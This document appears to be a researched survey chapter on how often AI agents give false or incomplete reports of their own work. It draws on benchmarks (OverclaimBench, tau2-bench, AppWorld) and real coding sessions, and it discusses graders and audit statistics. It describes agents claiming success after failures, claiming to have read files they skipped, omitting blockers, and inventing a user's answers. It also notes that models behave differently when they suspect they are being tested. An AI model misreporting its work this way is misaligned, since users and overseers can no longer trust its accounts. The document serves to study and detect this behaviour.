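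People miss defects even when they read carefully. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators independently read 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One flagged defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one annotator had missed a real defect. The annotators had only the transcripts, and someone who can open the order itself is more likely to notice a mistake in it.

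### Advani's study of false completion reports

An operator who has no access to the records an agent changed, or no time to write a check for every kind of promise, can instead use a grader that reads the transcript. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well such graders detect false completion reports, which the paper calls "false success".

Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service in which a program compares the final state with the required one. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families from its public leaderboard. The agent failed the task in 1,730 of those runs, and in 616 of the failures it ended by claiming success.

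| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False reports as a share of failures | As a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The 36% and the 6% describe the same 616 runs. A customer told "your refund has been processed" would want a third figure, the share of such claims that are false. That share is 7% if all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, and higher if fewer did.

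In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check the result, which may be why false reports were so rare there. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because there was only one such domain, with 15 false reports. False reports made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer in its written reasoning that an action must have worked, without checking.

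The second data set comes from AppWorld, in which coding agents run errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The models are much older and include GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani left out two agent designs that never recorded "fail", as well as runs with no recorded status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (76%), the agent had recorded "success". According to the paper's appendix, these agents recorded "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false.

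#### How Advani labelled the runs

Advani sorted the failed tau2-bench runs by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Those such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as false reports of success, and those such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed" as honest failures. The search found 616 false reports and 753 honest failures. Another 361 messages matched both lists or neither, and Advani labelled them ambiguous. If all of those were false reports, the total would be 977, or 10% of all runs.

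A person then labelled 200 of the runs, half from each of the two clear groups, before seeing the program's labels. The person and the program agreed on 91.5% of these runs, with a kappa of 0.86. This supports the phrase lists for clear cases, but the sample contained no ambiguous ones.

The labels may also count a truthful report as a false success, because a run fails if the final state is wrong in any respect and the phrase search does not test the particular claim the agent made. For example, an agent might cancel a booking against company policy and truthfully report the cancellation. The person who checked the labels saw the whole run and could have caught some of these cases, but the paper does not count them separately.

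#### How well the graders did

Advani measured the graders by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each grader gives every run a suspicion score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false report scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect grader has an AUROC of 1.

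Suppose two false reports score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each false report with each success gives six pairs. The false report scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Five LLM judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) read 295 tau2-bench runs under several sets of instructions. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 when given the full task specification instead. All five models are now old, so these results don't show how a current model would do.

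Simple text classifiers did much better. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the distinctive ones, and learn from labelled runs which of them go with false reports. On tasks absent from their training data, one classifier scored 0.83 and a simpler one scored 0.85. A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for an LLM judge. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored 0.70 at best, so operators need examples from their own domain. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the simpler classifier's score rose to 0.83.

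Advani also measured what share of the false reports a person would find by reviewing the 10% of runs that each grader scored highest. The share was 72% for the classifier and 13% for the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the two graders worked on different mixes of runs. The paper's precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false reports, against about 45% of the judge's, so reviewing 10% of the judge's runs could find at most 22% of the false ones. The judge still did badly, since 58% of the runs it flagged were false reports and random selection would have given about 45%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false reports, where random selection would have given about 7%.

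The AppWorld scores, 0.95 for the classifier and at most 0.54 for the judges, don't measure how well either can tell completed work from failed work, because every run in that data had failed. The graders were separating false reports of success from honest reports of failure, which an operator can do by reading the status the agent recorded. Moreover, Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time with equal confidence and received an AUROC of 0.5.

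#### Do the labels and the classifier both rest on wording?

Advani used phrases in the closing message to label the false reports, then trained a classifier on text that included those phrases. The classifier might therefore have learned only to recognise the phrases, and nothing about whether the work was done. Advani offers three replies to this objection.

When Advani removed the 30 most informative words and phrases, AUROC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. But Advani divided the runs at random for this test, so the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, and a classifier could have scored well by recognising tasks that agents often fail. With no words removed, AUROC falls from 0.940 to 0.825 when the test tasks are kept out of the training data, so familiarity with the tasks helps. The removal test would be more convincing if Advani repeated it on unfamiliar tasks.

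Advani also trained a classifier on everything except the closing message, and it scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. This is better evidence that the rest of the run contains useful information, although scores this high suggest that the tasks overlapped here too.

The third reply is AppWorld, where the labels come from a database field and the classifier sees only the sequence of tool calls. This removes the shared wording, but it also changes the question by leaving out genuine successes, so the objection is only partly answered. The state checks and hand labels are good evidence that agents make false reports, but it is less certain how well the classifier would find them on a new system.

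#### Why confident wording misleads a judge

A confident closing message usually accompanies real success, so a judge that cannot see the database has some reason to trust it, but false reports contain the same wording. Three of the judges rated runs with wording that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than runs with wording that claimed success. The difference was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

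The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so Advani also changed the wording alone. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 runs, or 24%. The classifier changed its verdict on 10 of 50. Wording alone can therefore change the verdict of either kind of grader, though in most of these runs it did not.

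### The no-op test

To test whether an agent reports success without evidence, an operator can make success impossible. tianpan.co's *The Acknowledgment-Action Gap* proposes replacing a tool with a no-op, a version that does nothing and returns an empty result. The operator reruns a representative sample of real requests that need the tool and counts the replies that still end with a confident "Done". Every such reply is false, so the operator doesn't need to check the system's state.

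Disabling a tool and rerunning a real request should be done on a copy of the system, because the other tools still work and could send a real email. What the disabled tool returns also matters. Some tools return nothing when they succeed, so an agent that reads an empty result as success has made an understandable mistake. A second round in which the tool returns an explicit error is a clearer test of the model, if the runtime passes the error on. If the disabled tool returns "success", the test can't be used to judge the model, because the model was given false information.

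The count measures how often the agent reports success when a tool fails, not how often tools fail in normal use. An agent that says "Done" in 20% of no-op runs may rarely mislead anyone if its tools almost always work. The test is most useful for comparing versions, because the operator can give each one the same requests and the same broken tool. It can also expose faults in the operator's own systems. According to tianpan.co, many companies close tickets and compute success rates by searching the agent's last message for words like "sent" or "updated". Those systems would count the no-op runs as completed work.

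### How a grader's mistakes change the failure rate

Any grader that reads transcripts will make some mistakes, and they change the failure rate in a predictable way. Sensitivity is the share of broken promises that the grader flags as broken. Specificity is the share of kept promises that it correctly passes. The rate the grader reports is:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

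Suppose an agent breaks 100 of its 1,000 promises, a true failure rate of 10%. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly flags 80 of the broken promises and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 kept ones. It therefore reports 125 failures, or 12.5%.

Now suppose an update changes how the agent writes. It used to end with "The calendar now shows 4 p.m." and now ends with "All sorted." The grader is less likely to accept this as evidence that the work was done, and its specificity falls to 85%. It now wrongly flags 135 kept promises and reports 215 failures, or 21.5%. The reported failure rate has risen by nine points, although the agent breaks the same number of promises as before. Specificity has such a large effect because most promises are kept, so even a small error rate on those produces many false alarms.

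A change in wording can also hide failures. If the new version sounds more confident and the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% while specificity stays at 95%, the observed failure rate drops from 12.5% to 10.5%. Advani's rewriting experiment shows that confident wording can have this effect on real judges.

If the operator knows the grader's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

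true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates for errors in a screening test. In the example, it gives 0.075 / 0.75 before the update and 0.065 / 0.65 after it, which is 10% both times. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of cases whose true labels are known. For an audit, people would label that sample using the best evidence available. The sample has to include both promises the grader passed and promises it flagged.

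The operator needs a separate sample from each version. Correcting the 21.5% with the old specificity of 95% gives 0.165 / 0.75, or 22%, which is slightly worse than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but an LLM judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

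Separate samples did not fully solve the problem. When each model was corrected with its own error rates, the difference was close to zero, but the 95% interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so small errors in the estimates caused large errors in the result. Fiedler got the direction right with a different method, PPI++, which starts from the rate in the hand-labelled sample and uses the judge only to refine it, but it put Gemma 15 points ahead, about three times the true gap. Errors in the estimates matter with a decent grader too. In the example before the update, overestimating specificity by one point raises the corrected rate by about 1.2 points.

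If a grader reports no failures, no correction can recover the true failure rate, because the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever that rate is. Zhang and colleagues found that their ordering agent's automatic quality gate had passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human review confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, an LLM judge had flagged a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220 because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. An operator can check for this kind of fault by giving the grader some runs in which the agent did nothing but reported "Done". The grader should flag all of them.

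## How often do agents leave work undone or misreport it?

Published rates of misreporting by AI agents range from 1.8% of sessions to 80% of unfinished jobs. The studies cover different models, but differences in the jobs, definitions of failure and denominators probably explain much of the gap.

### What OverclaimBench tests

Some benchmarks provoke false reports by breaking a tool or hiding a file that the agent needs. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues instead set tasks that are long and tedious but that an agent can finish. The agent reviews a collection of files and writes a short brief:

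| Task | Material | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Code of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | Configuration files for a company's servers | 100 | 1 |
| Release check | Code of a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | Mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning | A software team's backlog of work | 519 | 3 |

The researchers planted the defects, including code that stores full payment-card numbers and a backup job that reports success while failing. The largest collection of files fills 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models, so each of those models had room for every file. The published comparison leaves out the four open-weight models.

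Each of the twelve models attempted each task 20 times. The proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts were neutral and asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, which gave it an obvious place to admit any work it had left undone.

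Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched if the agent received, through a tool result, at least one line that appears in no other file. Such a line can come from a search result, but a filename in a folder listing doesn't count. The measure also includes reading by subagents, which are helper agents that some agents use for parts of a job. It is lenient because seeing one line is enough, even in a file of several hundred lines.

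A program works out from the transcript which files the agent touched. If it missed any, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the agent's final reply and saved report alongside the coverage record, and decides whether the agent disclosed the gap. Every run ends up with one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | The agent saw something from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
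| Admission | It missed files and disclosed that its coverage was partial | 152 | 13.3% |
| Omission | It missed files and neither disclosed the gap nor claimed full coverage | 213 | 18.7% |
| Explicit overclaim | It missed files and claimed to have read them | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those runs (80.4%), the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming full coverage or not mentioning the gap. Overall, 55% of reviews were misleading.

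### Differences between models

| Model | Touched every file | Misleading, share of incomplete runs | Misleading, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 62% |
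| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 0% | 85% | 85% |

Among reviews that missed a file, GPT-5.6-sol's were misleading more often than Claude Sonnet 5's (95% against 83%). But GPT-5.6-sol missed files less often, so a smaller share of all its reviews were misleading.

The rate of misreporting also depends on whether it includes failing to mention a gap. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 100 runs, the fewest of the twelve models, but left the gap unmentioned in another 54. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it made a false claim in 36 runs and admitted the gap in 25. An auditor who looked only for false statements would rate Grok far above Opus.

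A run counts as incomplete even if the agent missed only one of 519 documents. In a second experiment with six of the models, agents working alone touched 87% of the files on average, so many incomplete reviews probably covered most of the material. But agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material were roughly as likely to claim a complete review as those that had seen almost all of it. Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

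### Does handing work to subagents help?

In the main test, agents could choose whether to use subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of its 100 runs and Claude Opus 5 in none. To test the effect of subagents, Smyth and colleagues ran the second experiment, in which an added instruction either required subagents or forbade them. Six Claude and GPT models attempted each task 20 times under each instruction, for a total of 1,200 runs.

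| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that missed a file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, share of those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, share of all runs | 46% | 31% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough. Smyth and colleagues conclude that it did not make the agents more honest, because a larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading. I put less weight on that increase than they do.

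The two percentages describe different sets of runs, because delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones. If a lone agent would have admitted the gap in most of those reviews, the misleading share of the reviews still incomplete would rise without any agent becoming less honest. Required delegation cut the total number of misleading reviews from 276 to 183. The number fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 5, where it rose from 45 to 48.

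Delegation could still make reports worse because the lead agent writes the brief from its subagents' summaries and may not know what they skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Honest admissions fell from 66 to 12 when the researchers required subagents, which is consistent with either explanation.

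### What a false claim can hide

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while runs that touched every file missed 32%. The overclaiming agents missed more mostly because they had read less, not because they made the false claim. When an agent had seen all the lines needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time, and otherwise only 2% of the time. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to look. The comparison pools all the tasks and models, so part of the difference between the 58% and 32% miss rates may reflect which reviews agents tend to finish.

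Agents also missed defects in files they had read. In one check, the researchers asked a model to sign off a faulty proof in a single file. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified it. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. A coverage check would pass such a report because the agent opened the file.

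### What OverclaimBench leaves out

OverclaimBench doesn't measure how often agents break promises. The user requests the review, and the verdict doesn't depend on whether the agent first promised to open every file. The tasks also end with the run, so they include no deferred promises such as "I'll send it tonight."

The rates come from demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which they acknowledge may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The study used only five tasks, which is a small sample even with many repeated runs per model.

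### Tests that compare words with tool calls

SPADE-Bench (Bu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents keep their promises. According to Smyth and colleagues, the benchmark scores how far an agent's tool calls diverge from the plan it declared, using simulated tools and pressure that the researchers add. But an agent can depart from a plan without breaking a promise, and agents may behave differently without the added pressure.

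*AgentDecept* (2026) introduces a benchmark that could separate those two conditions. It uses the simulated apps of AppWorld, the source of Advani's second data set, and pairs tasks that put the agent under pressure with matching tasks that don't. It compares the agent's report with what the agent saw and did, and distinguishes honestly reported failures from misleading reports.

Shin's benchmark measures the compliance gap, defined as the rate at which agents explicitly agree to a procedure minus the logged rate at which they follow it. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read files one at a time in all ten default sessions but never did, so its gap is 100 percentage points.

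That result depends heavily on the wording of the request. When Shin added an explicit instruction not to read the files in a batch, four of the six models reached 90% or more. Llama 3.3 reached only 10%, and GPT-4o stayed at 0%. A single correction during the session also restored compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

Compliance varied just as much with the procedure. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when the task required it, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. The masking task offered no batch tool, so the temptation to use one can't explain the failure. Shin argues that this happens because training rewards what evaluators can see in the text, such as a well-reasoned answer, and ignores the order of the steps behind it. The results fit that explanation, but the procedures may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty,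 so comparing the tasks doesn't isolate the effect of training.

### Complaints in real coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines real work rather than benchmark tasks chosen by researchers. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat. A language model, GPT-5.4, searched each session for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

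In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work. Typically it claimed that a feature worked, or that a test or upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. The figure doesn't include promises that the agent broke without claiming to have kept them.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes of misreporting, which affected at most 18% of sessions, and fewer if some sessions contained more than one. But this count leaves out false reports that the developer believed or worked around without complaining.

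Tang, Chen and colleagues found that objections of all kinds became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting grew as a share of them. The growing share does not show that agents misreported more often, since the total was shrinking. Part of the growth may also come from developers' increased use of command-line sessions later in the period, because misreporting makes up 27% of episodes there and 20% in code editors. The rise was not statistically significant within either setting.

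The researchers labelled the cause of about 48% of the misreporting episodes as impossible to determine from the conversation. By counting complaints, an operator can learn that something is wrong, but often not whether to look in the model or the runtime.

### Severe overselling

In a separate analysis, researchers had Claude Opus 5 check 8,600 real coding sessions for overselling, some from SWE-chat and some from their own work. They defined overselling as messages that would give a reasonable user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supported. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

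The researchers rated a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one such case, an agent was supposed to interview its user about a product's design, but its question tool returned blank answers all sixteen times. The agent invented the user's decisions, saved them in a file that other agents would rely on, and presented them as settled. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page, which was behind a login. The researchers counted this as overselling but not severe, because the user could check the menu at a glance and the agent had some grounds for its claim.

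The procedure risks missing severe cases in order to avoid reporting false ones. Whenever Opus 5 called a case severe, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the strongest argument it could that there was no overselling, then decided whether the verdict should stand. The judge's instructions also counted a lack of evidence of severity as a reason to answer no.

### Why the rates from real use are lower

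OverclaimBench's 80.4% is more than forty times the 1.8% rate, partly because it excludes every run in which the agent touched all the files. Over all runs, the OverclaimBench figure is 55%, or 36% for explicit false claims alone. Advani's rate falls in the same way, from 36% of failed runs to 6% of all runs.

Definitions of failure also differ widely. OverclaimBench counts an agent as overclaiming if it opens 518 of 519 documents and writes that it read them all. In a real session, the same claim would count as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as the release of untested code.

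Real sessions may also give agents fewer chances to misreport unfinished work. In the data Tang, Chen and colleagues collected, the median code editor session had three user messages, and the median Claude Code session had five. Many everyday requests are small enough for the agent to finish. Smyth and colleagues, by contrast, chose tasks that take patience, and the agent could skip files in every run.

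Detection may matter as much as any of these. OverclaimBench supplies a complete list of the files the agent should have opened, so a program can find every file it skipped, but a real session has no such list. The researchers who measured severe overselling found omissions harder to catch than false statements, because a judge has to check the entire transcript to confirm that something is missing. Omissions account for a third of the misleading runs in OverclaimBench, so a method that overlooks them will give a much lower rate.

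An invented example shows how both figures could be right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 real sessions involve a long review like those in OverclaimBench, and that agents report honestly in the other 900. At the benchmark's rate of 55%, 55 sessions end with a misleading report, or 5.5% of the total. If a third of those are severe, the rate of severe cases is 1.8%. Nobody has measured the proportions in this example, so the agreement between the figures isn't evidence about real agents. But the example does show that an operator whose agent mostly does long reviews could see a much higher rate than the low figure.

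The models also differ. Tang, Chen and colleagues used SWE-chat sessions from January to April 2026, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses they annotated from those sessions. OverclaimBench tested newer models from several companies.

### What developers measure themselves

Developers also test their models for misreporting. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but on two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the models' safety tests, has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

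An audit of promises would count this behaviour as a broken promise rather than as "blocked and disclosed". An operator who moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 could therefore see more follow-through failures even if the new model completed just as much work. OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so an operator who runs the same model in another runtime without similar instructions may see more of them.

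If models behave better when they suspect a test, the test can understate the problem, and an unchanged score could hide a decline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. The increase in unmentioned obstacles is harder to dismiss, because greater awareness of being tested should have reduced them.

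Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Such scores are most useful for comparing models that one company tested in the same way. They can't rank models from different companies unless the tasks and scoring rules match.

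After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI also tried to reduce this behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Nobody ran the same test on a version without this training, so the result doesn't show whether the training helped. Admitting that a task is impossible may also be a different skill from admitting to having stopped early on a possible one.

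### The figures and their denominators

| Figure | Denominator | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 1,140 OverclaimBench runs | The agent missed at least one file |
| 80.4% | 774 OverclaimBench runs that missed a file | The report claimed full coverage or left the gap unmentioned |
| 55% | 1,140 OverclaimBench runs | The same misleading reports, as a share of all runs |
| 35.9% | 1,140 OverclaimBench runs | The report explicitly claimed coverage that the agent did not have |
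| 93.8% | 195 incomplete runs with required subagents | The report was misleading |
| 58% | 1,237 checks for planted defects in overclaiming runs | The agent missed the defect |
| 32% | 1,055 checks for planted defects in runs that touched every file | The agent missed the defect |
| 100 points | 10 default sessions with Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of agreeing to a procedure minus rate of following it |
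| 22.58% | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | The agent misreported the state of its work |
| At most 18% | 20,574 real coding sessions | Sessions with at least one such episode |
| 1.8% | SWE-chat sessions that a language model judged | Severe overselling |

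## How much can a small audit show?

Suppose an operator checks 12 promises that an agent made before a runtime update and 12 that it made afterwards. The agent broke two of the first 12 and seven of the second, so its failure rate rose from 17% to 58%. Each rate is based on only 12 promises and could have been quite different for another 12, but many operators would see the rise and blame the update.

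### The uncertainty in each rate

The true failure rate is the share of promises the agent would break over a very large number of similar requests. An audit can only estimate it. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. If the agent's true rate before the update were 45%, it would break 5.4 promises out of 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The observed two lies almost exactly 1.96 standard deviations below that average, which is the conventional limit for a 95% interval, so 45% is the upper end. The same reasoning puts the lower end at about 5%. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of promises and z = 1.96, the formula for both ends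 is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the seven broken promises after the update, the interval runs from 32% to 81%.

The more familiar method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For two broken promises in 12, it gives −4% to 38%, although a failure rate can't be negative. If the agent broke none, the interval would have no width, as if the operator knew the rate was exactly zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for tests of language models, which often have thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using it on small tests. In their simulations with 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to their stated confidence level even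 in much smaller samples.

### Could chance explain the difference?

Fisher's exact test calculates how often a random shuffle would produce a split at least this uneven. The 24 verdicts can be pictured as cards, nine marked "broken" and 15 marked "kept", shuffled and dealt 12 to each version. The "before" pile gets two or fewer "broken" cards in 4.5% of deals, and the "after" pile does in another 4.5%. Together these make 8.9% after rounding, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.09.

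This result is not statistically significant by the conventional standard, which requires p to be below 0.05. The p-value calculation assumes that the update made no difference, so p isn't the probability that the update was harmless.

With samples this small, one verdict can decide the outcome. If the agent had broken eight promises after the update instead of seven, p would be 0.036. With six, it would be 0.19. An operator could therefore turn an inconclusive audit into a significant one by counting one partly kept promise differently. Comparing the two Wilson intervals by eye can't replace the test, because they can overlap even when the difference is significant, as they still would with eight broken promises.

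Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation instead of Fisher's test, which is conservative in small samples. The calculation starts by assuming that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each version, then updates those probabilities with the audit results. For this audit, it gives a 98% probability that the failure rate rose, which sounds far more decisive than a p-value of 0.09. But the 98% depends on the starting assumption, which treats a jump from 5% to 95% as no less likely than a rise from 5% to 6%. An operator who knows that most updates change very little should be less confident. The audit is a good reason to investigate the update, but it doesn't establish that the failure rate rose.

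### How many promises does an audit need?

An audit that finds no failures in 20 promises is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 14%. An agent that breaks 14% of its promises would keep 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 1%, the operator would need about 300 promises without a failure.

Comparing two versions takes more data than many operators expect. The power of an audit is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of promises per version is roughly:

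n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. For 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200. The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| True failure rates | Promises needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 30% | About 60 |
| 10% and 50% | About 20 |

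Fisher's test needs slightly more. The office assistant in the example ledger made eight checkable promises in a week, so it would take about six months to collect 200 for each version.

The audit of two dozen promises was therefore unlikely to give a clear answer. Even if the true rates were exactly 17% and 58%, Fisher's test would give a p-value below 0.05 in only 43% of such audits. An operator can do this calculation before reading any transcripts, and may then decide to wait for more data or to look only for large changes.

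### The same agent, eight times

A browser-agent experiment shows how much a measured failure rate can vary when nothing has changed. A lone researcher gave agents short tasks on web pages. After each run, a program checked the page against a success condition hidden from the agent and recorded whether the agent's account matched the result.

In one task, the agent had to log in to a site. The page showed a "Logout" link once the login had worked. An agent running on Llama-3.3-70B often logged in, wrote that the link indicated a successful login, then clicked the link and logged itself out. It reported success anyway. The researcher ran this task in eight batches with the same code and prompt, at a temperature of zero. (The limit on steps was eight or 12, which made no difference to the pattern.) These are the false reports of success in each batch:

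| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 20 |

The rate ranges from 10% to 60%. A chi-squared test suggests that chance could explain this spread, though the researcher took it as a sign of instability because it had widened as the runs accumulated.

Across all the batches, the agent made 34 false reports in 89 runs, or 38%. If that were its true rate every time, a batch of ten would contain 3.8 false reports on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The test measures how far each batch departs from its expected count, squares the distance, divides it by the variance that chance would produce, and adds up the results:

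χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / [n × 0.38 × (1 − 0.38)]

The total is about 7.6. Chance alone would give 7 on average, because eight batches compared with their own overall rate have seven degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.37, so a constant rate would produce at least this much spread more than a third of the time. The data are consistent with a constant rate, though the test can't rule out a modest drift.

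If an operator ran the batch with one false report before an update and the batch with six after it, the update would seem to have made false reports six times as common. In the opposite order, it would seem to have fixed most of the problem. Batches that agree closely can also mislead. Before settling on the final set-up, the researcher ran three batches with rates of 60%, 60% and 50%, and nearly published them as a stable figure.

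### Why each request needs several runs

Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that "one run is one draw." If an agent succeeds at a request half of the time both before and after an update, one attempt on each version will show a success followed by a failure in a quarter of cases, and the reverse in another quarter.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in 60,000 attempts at programming tasks. They tested three models in two runtimes at two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on the same 500 tasks. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The variation would be much larger with only 12 tasks, because a standard deviation of 1.5 points across 500 similar tasks corresponds to about ten points across 12.

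Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Rounding in the servers' arithmetic and the way they group requests can still change a token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and that these small differences led the agent to different strategies. As with the office tasks in ThinkingBox, one success did not guarantee another. In one runtime, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks on at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five.

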